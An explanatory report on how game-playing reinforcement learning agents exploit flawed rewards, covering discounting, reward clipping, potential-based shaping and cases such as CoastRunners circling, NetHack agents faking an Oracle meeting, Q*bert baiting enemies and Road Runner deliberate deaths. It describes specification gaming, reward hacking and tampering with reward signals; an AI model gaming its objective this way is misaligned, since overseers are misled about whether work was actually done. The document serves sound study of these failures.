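# How game-playing reinforcement learning agents misread game elements and exploit indirect rewards

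## How a video game becomes a training objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Researchers have tested it on video games since the early 2010s. Games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time, and, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), their makers have spent years tuning them to elicit complex behaviour from people. Most games also keep a score that rises when the player does well, and the simplest way to set up training is to use that score as the reward.

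Game designers design scoring for people, who know without being told that they have to finish a race to win it. An agent trained from scratch lacks this knowledge. It may earn a lot of reward without doing what the designers intended. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent drove its boat in circles to collect points and never finished the course. An agent may also earn nothing because the reward is behind a locked door and it hasn't learned that the key opens the door. Explaining either outcome requires some knowledge of what the game and the agent exchange during training.

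### The training loop

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as a push of the joystick. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, which is very often zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an episode, which is one playthrough from start to finish.

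Since rewards arrive at different times, "more reward" needs a definition. The usual one is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose. Suppose a game offers two routes. The quick route gives 1 point on each of the first five steps and then nothing more. The slow route gives nothing for ten steps and then 10 points. Without discounting, the slow route is worth 10 points and the quick route 5. With γ = 0.9, the quick route is worth more, at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, compared with 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, for the slow route. With γ = 0.99, the slow route is worth more, at about 9.0 compared with 4.9.

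So an agent that settles for small rewards may be correctly maximizing its training objective. More generally, Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that which policy is best depends on γ. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers train most Atari agents on the discounted sum of rewards but evaluate them on the undiscounted sum. They do this because agents tend to score better when trained with discounting, even though it discourages them from delaying a reward.

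Many Atari agents learn by predicting the return that will follow each possible action. After each step, the training procedure moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. A reward first changes the estimates for the moments just before it, then those for earlier moments. It has no effect until the agent has encountered it, and the first encounter depends largely on luck. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early paper on the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent began with entirely random actions, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames.

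### From cartridge to learning problem

The standard collection of games for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The software wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, and turns each game into a learning problem of the same form.

By default, the observation is one frame of the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. An agent can instead read the console's 128 bytes of working memory. In the original benchmark, agents that read memory did no better than agents that read the screen, even though the memory holds the actual state of the game. Bellemare and colleagues took this as a sign that the screen image carries structure that is hard to extract from the raw bits.

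Later agents rarely receive the raw frame. A typical procedure shrinks it to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, repeats each chosen action for four frames, and stacks the last four processed images into one input. The agent needs several images because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. It chooses from the 18 actions possible with an Atari joystick and its single button.

The software calculates the reward as the change in the accumulated score between frames. If the score goes from 300 to 350, the reward is 50. This calculation can go wrong. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that in the game Asterix the score counter rolls over at one million, and the emulator then gives a reward of minus one million. The agent therefore received an enormous penalty for playing almost perfectly, where a person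 would understand that the counter had started over.

An episode begins after a reset and ends when the game is over or after a fixed number of frames. The frame limit exists because in games like Tennis, an agent could prolong an episode indefinitely by not serving. In the original benchmark, the best policy found for Tennis was to do nothing, because this avoided losing points.

Developers must also decide whether losing a life ends a training episode. DQN's developers chose to end it there, so that no reward could follow a death. Machado and colleagues grant that agents often have trouble learning what a lost life means if only "game over" ends the episode. They still recommend using "game over" alone, because the life signal is game-specific knowledge and other researchers had found that it can hurt performance. Castro shows that this choice can change DQN's results a great deal, and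 that two popular software libraries end episodes at a lost life by default while two others do not.

Some games award single points and others thousands, which makes it hard to use the same learning settings for all of them. The 2013 DQN paper therefore changed the rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zeros alone. Researchers call this reward clipping. The paper acknowledged that clipping prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both are worth 1 after clipping.

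Clipping can give worse play a higher total reward. In the example of the two routes, it reduces the slow route's single reward of 10 to 1, which at γ = 0.99 is worth about 0.9, compared with 4.9 for the quick route. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same problem in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row lead to one reward of 300. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, so knocking the pins over one by one earns more, and their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. Alternatives include Pop-Art, the method of the 2016 paper, which rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the rewards intact. But clipping remains part of the standard account of DQN, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still warns that maximising clipped rewards differs from maximising the game's score.

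A high score, even unclipped, does not always show that an agent has mastered a game. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. In Bank Heist, the agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. Claims of superhuman play also depend on which humans the agent is compared with. On the usual scale, random play is 0%, a human baseline is 100%, and the median world record is about 4,400%. Measured against the world records instead, the best agent in the 2019 comparison reached a median of 3.1%. Agents have improved since then, though the way their reward is constructed has changed much less. Castro reports that many researchers now regard the Atari set as saturated.

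### A key, a door, a coin and a score display

A simple example game takes place on one screen. A small figure stands on the left, a key lies on a ledge, a locked door blocks the way to the right, and a coin sits behind the door. Touching the coin adds 100 points and completes the level, and nothing else earns points. A row of digits at the top shows the current score.

A person who has never played this game already knows almost enough to play it. They know that keys open doors, so the ledge is worth the climb even though the key earns no points. They also know that coins are good to have, and that the score is a record of their progress, which they can ignore while they climb. Toromanoff and colleagues make the same point about Atari games in general, where knowing beforehand to climb ladders and avoid skulls helps players recognize promising moves long before they score any points.

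The agent receives a grid of brightness values and, separately, a reward. In this grid, the key is a few pale pixels that vanish when the figure overlaps them, and the door is a column of pixels that sometimes stops the figure. The digits are also pixels. They change when the reward arrives, but nothing in the input marks them as a count, and the agent could just as well come to use them as a landmark. The agent can learn what these patterns are for only from how rewards follow actions.

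In this report, the key, door, coin and digits are called *representational elements*, which are things on the screen or in the game's memory that stand for something else to a human player. The coin's 100 points are called an *indirect reward*, which means either a reward attached to something that normally accompanies or leads to the intended goal, as the coin accompanies completing the level, or a reward that comes only after many unrewarded steps. Neither term is established in the field.

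### Four kinds of failure

Small changes to the imagined game produce quite different failures, which are easy to confuse when one only watches the agent play.

The reward may encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose the designer tries to help the agent by adding a point whenever the figure picks up the key. If the figure can drop the key and pick it up again, the best policy may be to repeat this until time runs out and never open the door. An extra reward for an intermediate step is called a shaping reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are potential-based, a mathematical form in which the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop. A reward can also encourage the wrong behavior without any shaping. They give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one.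 Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

A reward can also be meant for the right event but be triggered by something that only looks like it. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for opening the door, and a program detects this by looking for a dark patch where the door used to be. If the agent's character is dark, it can earn the reward by standing in front of the closed door. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

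Suppose now that the reward is right and the check is sound, but the coin lies at the far right of every training level. Getting the coin and running to the right-hand edge then earn the same reward, so the agent may learn either. If the coin is later moved to the middle, the agent may run past it, as happened in the CoinRun experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but competently pursues the wrong goal. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and accumulated negative rewards. When the agent's view was flipped upside down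 instead, it got stuck. Only the first result counts as goal misgeneralisation, because a stuck agent is not competently pursuing any goal.

Finally, the reward may be right but too remote to learn from. In the game as first described, an agent that presses buttons at random has to reach the ledge, take the key, return to the door and walk through before it receives its first reward. Bellemare and colleagues calculate that, with 18 actions at 60 frames a second, a single second of play allows about 10⁷⁵ button sequences. Many of these produce the same movement, so the figure exaggerates the difficulty, but the key and the coin are much more than a second apart. An agent that fails for this reason has not learned anything wrong, because it has received no reward to learn from.

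### Specification gaming and its disputed borders

The first two failures, a reward given for the wrong thing and a check that accepts a false sign, are known as specification gaming. In a DeepMind article from April 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna had used the phrase two years earlier for a public list of examples compiled from several older collections. The list began with about 30 entries and had around 60 by the time of the article; *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) counted more than 70. Goal misgeneralisation has a separate public list, for which DeepMind (2022) invited submissions.

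Because the definition depends on what someone intended, it is awkward to apply to games. Krakovna and colleagues accept that if the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole has passed, since it found a new way to achieve what the researchers specified. They place such tricks on a spectrum with admired moves like Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which startled Go experts, and concede that there is no objective way to separate the two ends.

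Strictly speaking, only specification gaming is a failure of specification, because only in that case is the fault in the reward or check that the designers wrote. But Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, and on that view a designer who puts every coin on the right has also misspecified the task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists underspecification among the causes of a misspecified goal. It also treats an agent's tampering with its own reward signal as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had discussed it under specification gaming. *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises the more basic question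 of whether one can pick out a single, privileged "specified goal" at all.

Papers also use the term "reward hacking" differently. Dharna and colleagues treat it as another name for specification gaming, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) calls the two closely related but uses "reward hacking" more for attacks on the reward signal or the evaluation.

These disagreements probably matter less for games than for general-purpose systems, because researchers can read the code that defines a game's reward, and can move the coin and run the agent again. Diagnosing the failure is worthwhile because a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong fix. The agent that ran to the right needed training levels with the coin in other places. A better reward for the coin would not have helped, since that reward was already correct. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about reward hacking, where a flawed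 reward needs to be replaced and a bug in the game needs to be fixed, although they add that the boundary between the two is "necessarily fuzzy".

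## CoastRunners: points along the course instead of a finished race

In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent that scored very well in the boat-racing game CoastRunners without finishing the race. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course.

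According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), the company included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

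### What OpenAI reported

Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm or report how many times they trained the agent, how long an episode lasted, or whether other training runs also ended in the lagoon. They give no raw scores, and they do not describe the people in the comparison or what those people were trying to do. People who are trying to win a race will probably hit fewer targets than people who know that only points count. So the 20 percent figure is good evidence that circling earns more than ordinary play, but weaker evidence about how the agent would compare with a person who knew about the lagoon.

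The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists OpenAI's post as the only report of the case. Later descriptions seem to derive from the same post, and at least one adds an error. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and group it with the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, but OpenAI trained the agent on Universe, a platform it had released sixteen days before the post. OpenAI explained in *Universe* (2016) that agents on this platform look at the pixels on a screen and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. Clark wrote in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that Universe relied partly on Kongregate's web games, and OpenAI describes its CoastRunners screenshot as a web game. The error does not affect the lesson that Dharna and colleagues draw, but the different platform means that the usual Atari settings, such as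 clipped rewards, may not apply to this agent.

### Why circling earned more than racing

OpenAI gave no point values, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each, that completing it takes 800 steps, and that the episode ends at the finish line. One circle in the lagoon takes 100 steps and hits three targets, for 300 points. The boat then earns 2.5 points per step while racing and 3 while circling. Without discounting, three plans earn these totals:

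| Plan | Episode of 1,000 steps | Episode of 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Circle until time runs out | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Circle, then finish just in time | 2,600 | 14,600 |

Circling earns slightly more points per step, but most of its advantage in the long episode comes from the rule that finishing ends the episode. A boat that crosses the line after 800 steps loses the points it could have earned in the remaining 4,200.

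A bonus for finishing, however large, would not produce a proper race, because the boat could collect the same bonus by circling for as long as possible and finishing just in time. With these numbers, that is the best plan in both the short and the long episode for any bonus above 400 points. Even to make an immediate finish beat endless circling, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000 points in the short episode and 13,000 in the long one, so a bonus just large enough for short episodes would be too small for long ones.

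The designer has to penalize time to get a quick finish. If the penalty is 4 points per step, the boat loses a net 1 point for each step in the lagoon. This penalty and a finishing bonus of 1,000 points together make the direct race the best of the three plans at both lengths.

Discounting makes the bonus much weaker. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 800 steps from now counts for 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.0003 of a point, so a bonus of 13,000 is worth about 4 points at the start of the race. If the other points arrive evenly, circling has a discounted value of about 300 and racing about 250, and the bonus would have to be roughly 155,000 to close the gap. Clipping would weaken the bonus further, since it would then count for no more than a single target.

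### Shaping rewards that an agent cannot farm

Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a badly designed shaping reward. This is not quite accurate, because a shaping reward supplements another reward, and OpenAI reported no separate reward for finishing the race. Still, the theory of shaping shows exactly what was wrong with the targets.

The problem was known before CoastRunners. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. Because they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every move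 in the right direction also earns 3 points, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so an agent can shuttle between two positions indefinitely and gain 1 point every two steps.

The paper that Klassen's slides present, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), contains the standard solution. The designer first assigns a number to every state of the game, called its potential and written Φ. States closer to the goal would usually get higher numbers. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ by an action a is then

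F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting, so that γ = 1, and the agent moves from A to B to C and back to A. Its extra reward is

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the loop earns no extra points whatever numbers the designer picked. In Klassen's example, the positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points in all, as it would without shaping.

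The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners cannot be potential-based. After one circle, the boat is back where it started, with the same three targets in front of it. A potential-based reward would add up to zero over that circle, because the starting and ending states are the same and so have the same potential. In the invented example, the game gives the boat 300 points.

The contradiction arises because the targets reappear. If they stayed down, the state of the game would include which ones the boat had already hit, and Φ could be 100 times the number hit. Each target would give its reward only once, and no loop would earn anything. This would still not be entirely safe. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in games that end, the potential must also be zero in every final state. Otherwise the agent can gain by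 choosing one ending over another. Here the boat could gain by delaying its finish to hit targets it had missed.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop don't always sum to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that single moves around a loop may well earn positive shaping rewards. Suppose that Φ is minus the number of steps to the finish and γ is 0.99. A boat that idles ten steps from the line receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10, or 0.1 points, on every step. If it idles forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 10, the same total it would collect by driving straight to the line. In general, shaping changes the return of every trajectory from a starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), a result that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states for single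 trajectories and for policies. The ranking of policies therefore does not change.

This also limits potential-based shaping, which preserves whatever goal the original reward sets. If that reward is zero everywhere, all policies remain tied. OpenAI would first have needed to reward finishing the race, and could then have added a potential that rises with distance along the course.

Shaping can speed up learning. Bahrpeyma explains that for a simple form of Q-learning that keeps its estimates in a table, shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at the potentials instead of at zero, so the agent begins with a hint about which states are promising. Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping in small grids, including one where the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Their potential rose with the number of flags collected, much as one might have wanted the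 boat's targets to work, and they report substantial reductions in learning time. The size of the benefit depends on how good the designer's potentials are.

### A boat race with a hidden measure of success

A year after OpenAI's post, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) recreated the CoastRunners problem on a small grid. The agent moves a boat around a track one cell at a time. It receives the grid as numbers, so it has no complicated picture to interpret. The boat is supposed to sail clockwise, and the agent gets 3 points whenever the boat enters a tile marked with an arrow in the direction the arrow points. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

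The researchers also measured the boat's winding number, which the agent never observed. This is the boat's total clockwise motion around the track minus its total counter-clockwise motion. It let them record both reward and actual racing, whereas OpenAI had reported only a score and a description of the boat's behaviour.

The agent can step backwards off an arrow tile and then forwards onto it, collecting 3 points every two steps without advancing along the course. As with the bicycle, the reward gives points for moving forward but does not deduct them when the agent reverses. Leike and colleagues note that this reward is not potential-based.

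The researchers trained two kinds of agent that learn quite differently, A2C and Rainbow. They ran each with 20 random seeds for a million steps per run and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both kinds learned to collect a high reward while scoring poorly on the hidden measure, moving back and forth on the track instead of completing the race.

According to Leike and colleagues, moving back and forth in the gridworld earns the same reward as sailing around the track, whereas in CoastRunners circling earned more than racing. The gridworld agents probably settled on moving back and forth because two alternating moves are easier to learn than a full lap. If so, the intended behaviour has to earn more than the alternatives, not just as much.

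### StarCraft shields and NetHack monsters

The same gap in the reward appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of 2019, a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its developers wanted the agents to defeat the enemy quickly, and to help them learn, rewarded any damage to an enemy's health or shields. But the units of one StarCraft race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have finished off a Protoss unit, they learned to let its shields recover so they could damage them again.

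A potential-based version of the reward would have counted the enemy's remaining health and shields as a negative potential. The agents would then have gained points for damage and lost them when the enemy regenerated, so a full cycle would have earned nothing. Samvelyan explains the cause first-hand, but he gives no figures for how often the agents did this or how many battles they lost because of it. The developers later patched the exploit, and the agents then found a way to break the simulator itself.

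NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987, is a less clear-cut case. The goal, which players call Ascension, is to descend through a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A program can easily detect Ascension, but agents achieve it so rarely that they would learn nothing if it were the only reward. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the NetHack Challenge at the 2021 NeurIPS conference "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

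The agents had found a renewable source of points, like the boat in its lagoon. They earned their points legitimately, unlike the agents in a later NetHack task that made themselves hallucinate to fake a meeting with a character called the Oracle. But the comparison with CoastRunners is imperfect. Any competent player can finish a boat race, whereas Ascension was far beyond these agents. Deeper levels are also more dangerous, so an agent that left the early levels might have died sooner. Camping shows that the score is a poor measure of progress towards Ascension, but it is weaker evidence that the agents would have made much more progress with a better reward.

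### Whether the agent did anything wrong

One can object that none of these agents made a mistake. The CoastRunners agent was trained to score points, and it scored more than human players did. Leike and colleagues raise this objection to their own boat race environment, asking how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than sailing around the track. Krakovna and colleagues likewise attribute specification gaming to the task description, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

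In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classifier has filed CoastRunners under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Elsewhere in the same entry, the case is labelled a specification problem. That label fits much better, because the agent was maximising the score that OpenAI had given it as its goal.

The problem is just as serious if the algorithm was working properly, as the objection holds, because a better algorithm will not help and may hurt. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. A less capable CoastRunners agent might never have learned to time its circles and might have driven around the course instead.

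Leike and colleagues add that problems of this kind do not correct themselves. Training pushes an agent to stop crashing into walls because crashes lose it reward, but it gives an agent no incentive to stop exploiting a faulty reward. More training would probably have made the boat better at circling in the lagoon.

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in its benchmark to measure how well agents race, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that this agent raced 20 percent better than people.

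### How much the track mattered

Dharna and colleagues argue that the reward function alone does not explain the failure. They think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon. They do not report testing this on an altered track.

They seem partly right, judging by the invented numbers. Suppose the circle takes 200 steps instead of 100 because the targets reappear more slowly. Circling now earns 1.5 points per step, less than the 2.5 for racing. In an episode of 5,000 steps, endless circling earns 7,500 points, while circling for 4,200 steps and then completing the course earns 8,300. With this change, the boat would finish, but very late. Racing from the start would be the best plan only if the game also began a new lap at the finish line instead of ending the episode.

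The gridworld results are a reason not to overstate the lagoon's role. The gridworld track had no lagoon or other special spot, yet both agents failed to race because they could repeatedly collect the reward for the same bit of progress. Removing a feature like the lagoon helps only if the agent can't collect repeated rewards elsewhere on the track.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping rewards don't change the best policy, and that no other form can be guaranteed to preserve it without more knowledge of the environment. Bahrpeyma notes that this means only that no other form is safe in all environments, not that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, as people sometimes assume. Points for targets could have been harmless on a different course, but OpenAI would have had to check the course to know.

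### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Clark and Amodei recommend designing reward functions carefully and suggest three ways to rely on them less. They do not report trying any of these on CoastRunners.

They suggest that the agent could learn by imitating human demonstrations of the task. Since nearly everyone tries to finish the race, the agent would too, which would very likely have kept the boat out of the lagoon. However, an agent that only imitates people will have trouble racing better than they do. If its developers then trained it further on the score, circling would again earn more than racing.

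People could also judge the agent's episodes, or share control with it. Clark and Amodei say "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough. That is plausible here, because anyone watching can see that the boat is on fire and going in circles instead of racing. Learning a reward from human judgement is harder when the failure is difficult to see, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Leike and colleagues caution that agents can still exploit a learned reward if it is slightly wrong in situations where people gave too little feedback.

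The most ambitious suggestion is to train an agent on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. Most racing games are about finishing, so the agent might assume that this one is too, whatever its score counts. Clark and Amodei think this is closer to how a person approaches an unfamiliar game, but they also describe how it could fail. An agent might learn from many racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, and wrongly apply this where leaving the road is dangerous. If a neural network infers the reward, it may also assign high values to situations that correspond to no sensible goal, and an agent that maximises this reward could seek them out.

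Leike and colleagues discuss another approach, in which the agent treats its given reward as evidence of what its designers want. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others had an agent infer the intended behaviour from the stated reward and ask a person when the intention was unclear. In CoastRunners, such an agent would have to notice that points for targets could mean either "collect points" or "follow the course", and ask OpenAI which it meant before settling on collecting points in the lagoon.

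## Tetris, Q*bert, Road Runner and River Raid: pauses, lives, levels and fuel

The targets in CoastRunners were meant to be hit for points, but games also contain elements that track or control play. A life counter limits how often the player can fail, a level number records progress, a fuel gauge limits how long a flight can last, and a pause button stops the clock. A person knows these roles before starting. A program that looks only for rising numbers may use all of them as sources of reward, and it can then benefit from dying on purpose, replaying an easy level or stopping play altogether.

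### Tetris: an objective read from memory

The programmer Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console of the 1980s. The program works out an objective from a recording of a person playing, then searches for button presses that raise this objective. It does not use reinforcement learning, receives no reward from the game and trains no policy. Murphy published the paper on 1 April at a humorous conference, but he insists that the work is real.

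Games usually store important information at fixed locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory. In Super Mario Bros., separate bytes hold the number of lives, the world and the level. Murphy did not tell the program what each byte meant. The program assumes that winning always raises some value, so it looks for bytes that went up while the person played.

A single byte is not enough to track progress. When Mario advances from level 4 of world 1 to level 1 of world 2, the level byte falls from 4 to 1. The program therefore compares lists of bytes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry that differs. With the world first and the level second, (2, 1) is higher than (1, 4).

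The program builds each list by adding randomly chosen bytes, as long as the resulting value never falls during the stretch of play it is examining. It does this many times, for the whole recording and for parts of it, and gives more weight to lists whose value ends much higher than it began. To play, it keeps 40 candidate button sequences of 50 to 800 frames (at most about 13 seconds of play), tries them in an emulator that can return to a saved state, commits to the ten frames that lead to the best results, and then starts again.

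These bytes are only proxies for progress, and some are poor ones. Frame counters and the current position in the music rise whatever the player does, so waiting often looked like an improvement. In Karate Kid, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but the program only tracks values that rise, so it could not count this as success. In Super Mario Bros., Mario finished one level and then jumped into a pit at the start of the next. Murphy thinks this happened because the jump set him back only one screen and the objective did not include lives.

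The program did worse at Tetris. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress. It stacked pieces without fitting them together and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed the start button and left the game paused.

Murphy explains a similar pause in Bubble Bobble more fully, and the explanation probably applies to Tetris too. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames when all the candidate sequences looked bad. Bytes such as the music position probably kept rising during the pause, so pausing looked like modest progress. The program resumed play when a good sequence turned up by chance, and it killed three monsters. In Tetris, by contrast, the stack was already too high for any sequence to save the game. The program could press start only because Murphy had pressed it in his own recording.

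An objective that counted completed lines would have removed the incentive to place pieces carelessly, but it would not have ruled out the pause, because once the stack is full, pausing and losing both add zero lines. A time limit that kept running during a pause would have left the two tied. Searching further ahead might have helped more, since the program could have predicted the consequences of bad stacking while there was still room to avoid them, but longer sequences are also harder to search. Removing the start button would also have prevented pausing, but Murphy was uneasy about blacklisting it because he wanted a method without rules for particular games. Agents in the Arcade Learning Environment cannot pause, because their 18 actions do not include it.

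### Q*bert: a life that pays for itself

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a type of method dating from the 1970s. Like reinforcement learning, it produces a policy, but it trains the network differently. Each round, it makes 798 randomly altered copies of the network and runs each copy for one episode. It then averages the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the best ones, and starts the next round from the result. Because the method uses only the copies' ranking by total score, it doesn't need to discount or clip rewards.

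The researchers let each episode include all of the player's lives, up to a limit of 25,000 steps, so that a policy could learn strategies that extend over several lives. In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms to complete a level, one policy learned an unexpected strategy of this kind. It collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The policy lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, and the policy kept repeating the cycle.

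Another policy completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. The researchers do not know why. Even this policy did not trigger the bug reliably, and it got a low score in 22 of 30 test episodes that differed only in their starting conditions.

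For their main comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on Q*bert three times. The final policies had mean scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The highest mean almost certainly comes from the bug, since eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would average about that much. So the bug appeared in one of the three runs, in about a quarter of that run's test episodes. The paper does not state how many runs learned to bait the enemy, or which ones. OpenAI's evolution strategy, which the researchers reimplemented for comparison, reached 12,775 in its best run.

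Baiting the enemy is worthwhile only if the episode continues after a death. If a lost life ended the episode, the policy could kill one enemy this way and would then score no more points. A longer planning horizon would not have prevented the baiting, because the evolution strategy already scored each policy on its whole episode. It could therefore find a strategy that loses a life now and makes up for it later. Ending the episode at a lost life would not have stopped the agent from exploiting the bug, which did not depend on dying. A reward for completed levels would have made both strategies pointless, but it would also have given the early, clumsy policies much less to learn from.

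### Road Runner: dying to repeat an easy level

In Road Runner, the player controls a cartoon bird chased along a road by a coyote. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. It starts with three lives, according to the game descriptions in *OCAtari* (2023), and loses one if the coyote catches it.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a "Score Exploit" that reinforcement learning agents often find in Road Runner. If the bird dies at a precise moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so the agent scores more by dying and repeating the easy part than by going on. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) also reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores on Road Runner through an exploit that differs greatly from human play. The best human demonstration in that paper scored 20,200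 points.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent has trouble abandoning the exploit. Suppose the agent reaches the end of Level 1 with three lives. Repeating part of the level earns 2,000 points, while a life spent on Level 2 earns an unskilled agent 400. If it goes straight on, its three lives earn 1,200 points. If it dies twice to repeat Level 1 and goes on with its last life, it earns 4,400. Now suppose the agent has mastered Level 2, so that each life there earns 10,000. Going straight on then earns 30,000, and the exploit only 14,000. Saunders and colleagues therefore call the exploit a local optimum, a policy that scores higher than any similar policy but is not the best overall. Unlike a human player, the agent gets stuck there, because it spends so little time on Level 2 that it hardly improves at it.

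In this example, a longer planning horizon makes no difference while the agent is unskilled, because the exploit already earns more over the whole game. More practice on Level 2 might help, as might a reward that makes dying worse than continuing to play.

Saunders and colleagues classed any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and tried to prevent these deaths by having a person intervene. For the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched the game in slow motion. Whenever the agent was about to do something fatal, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A second neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

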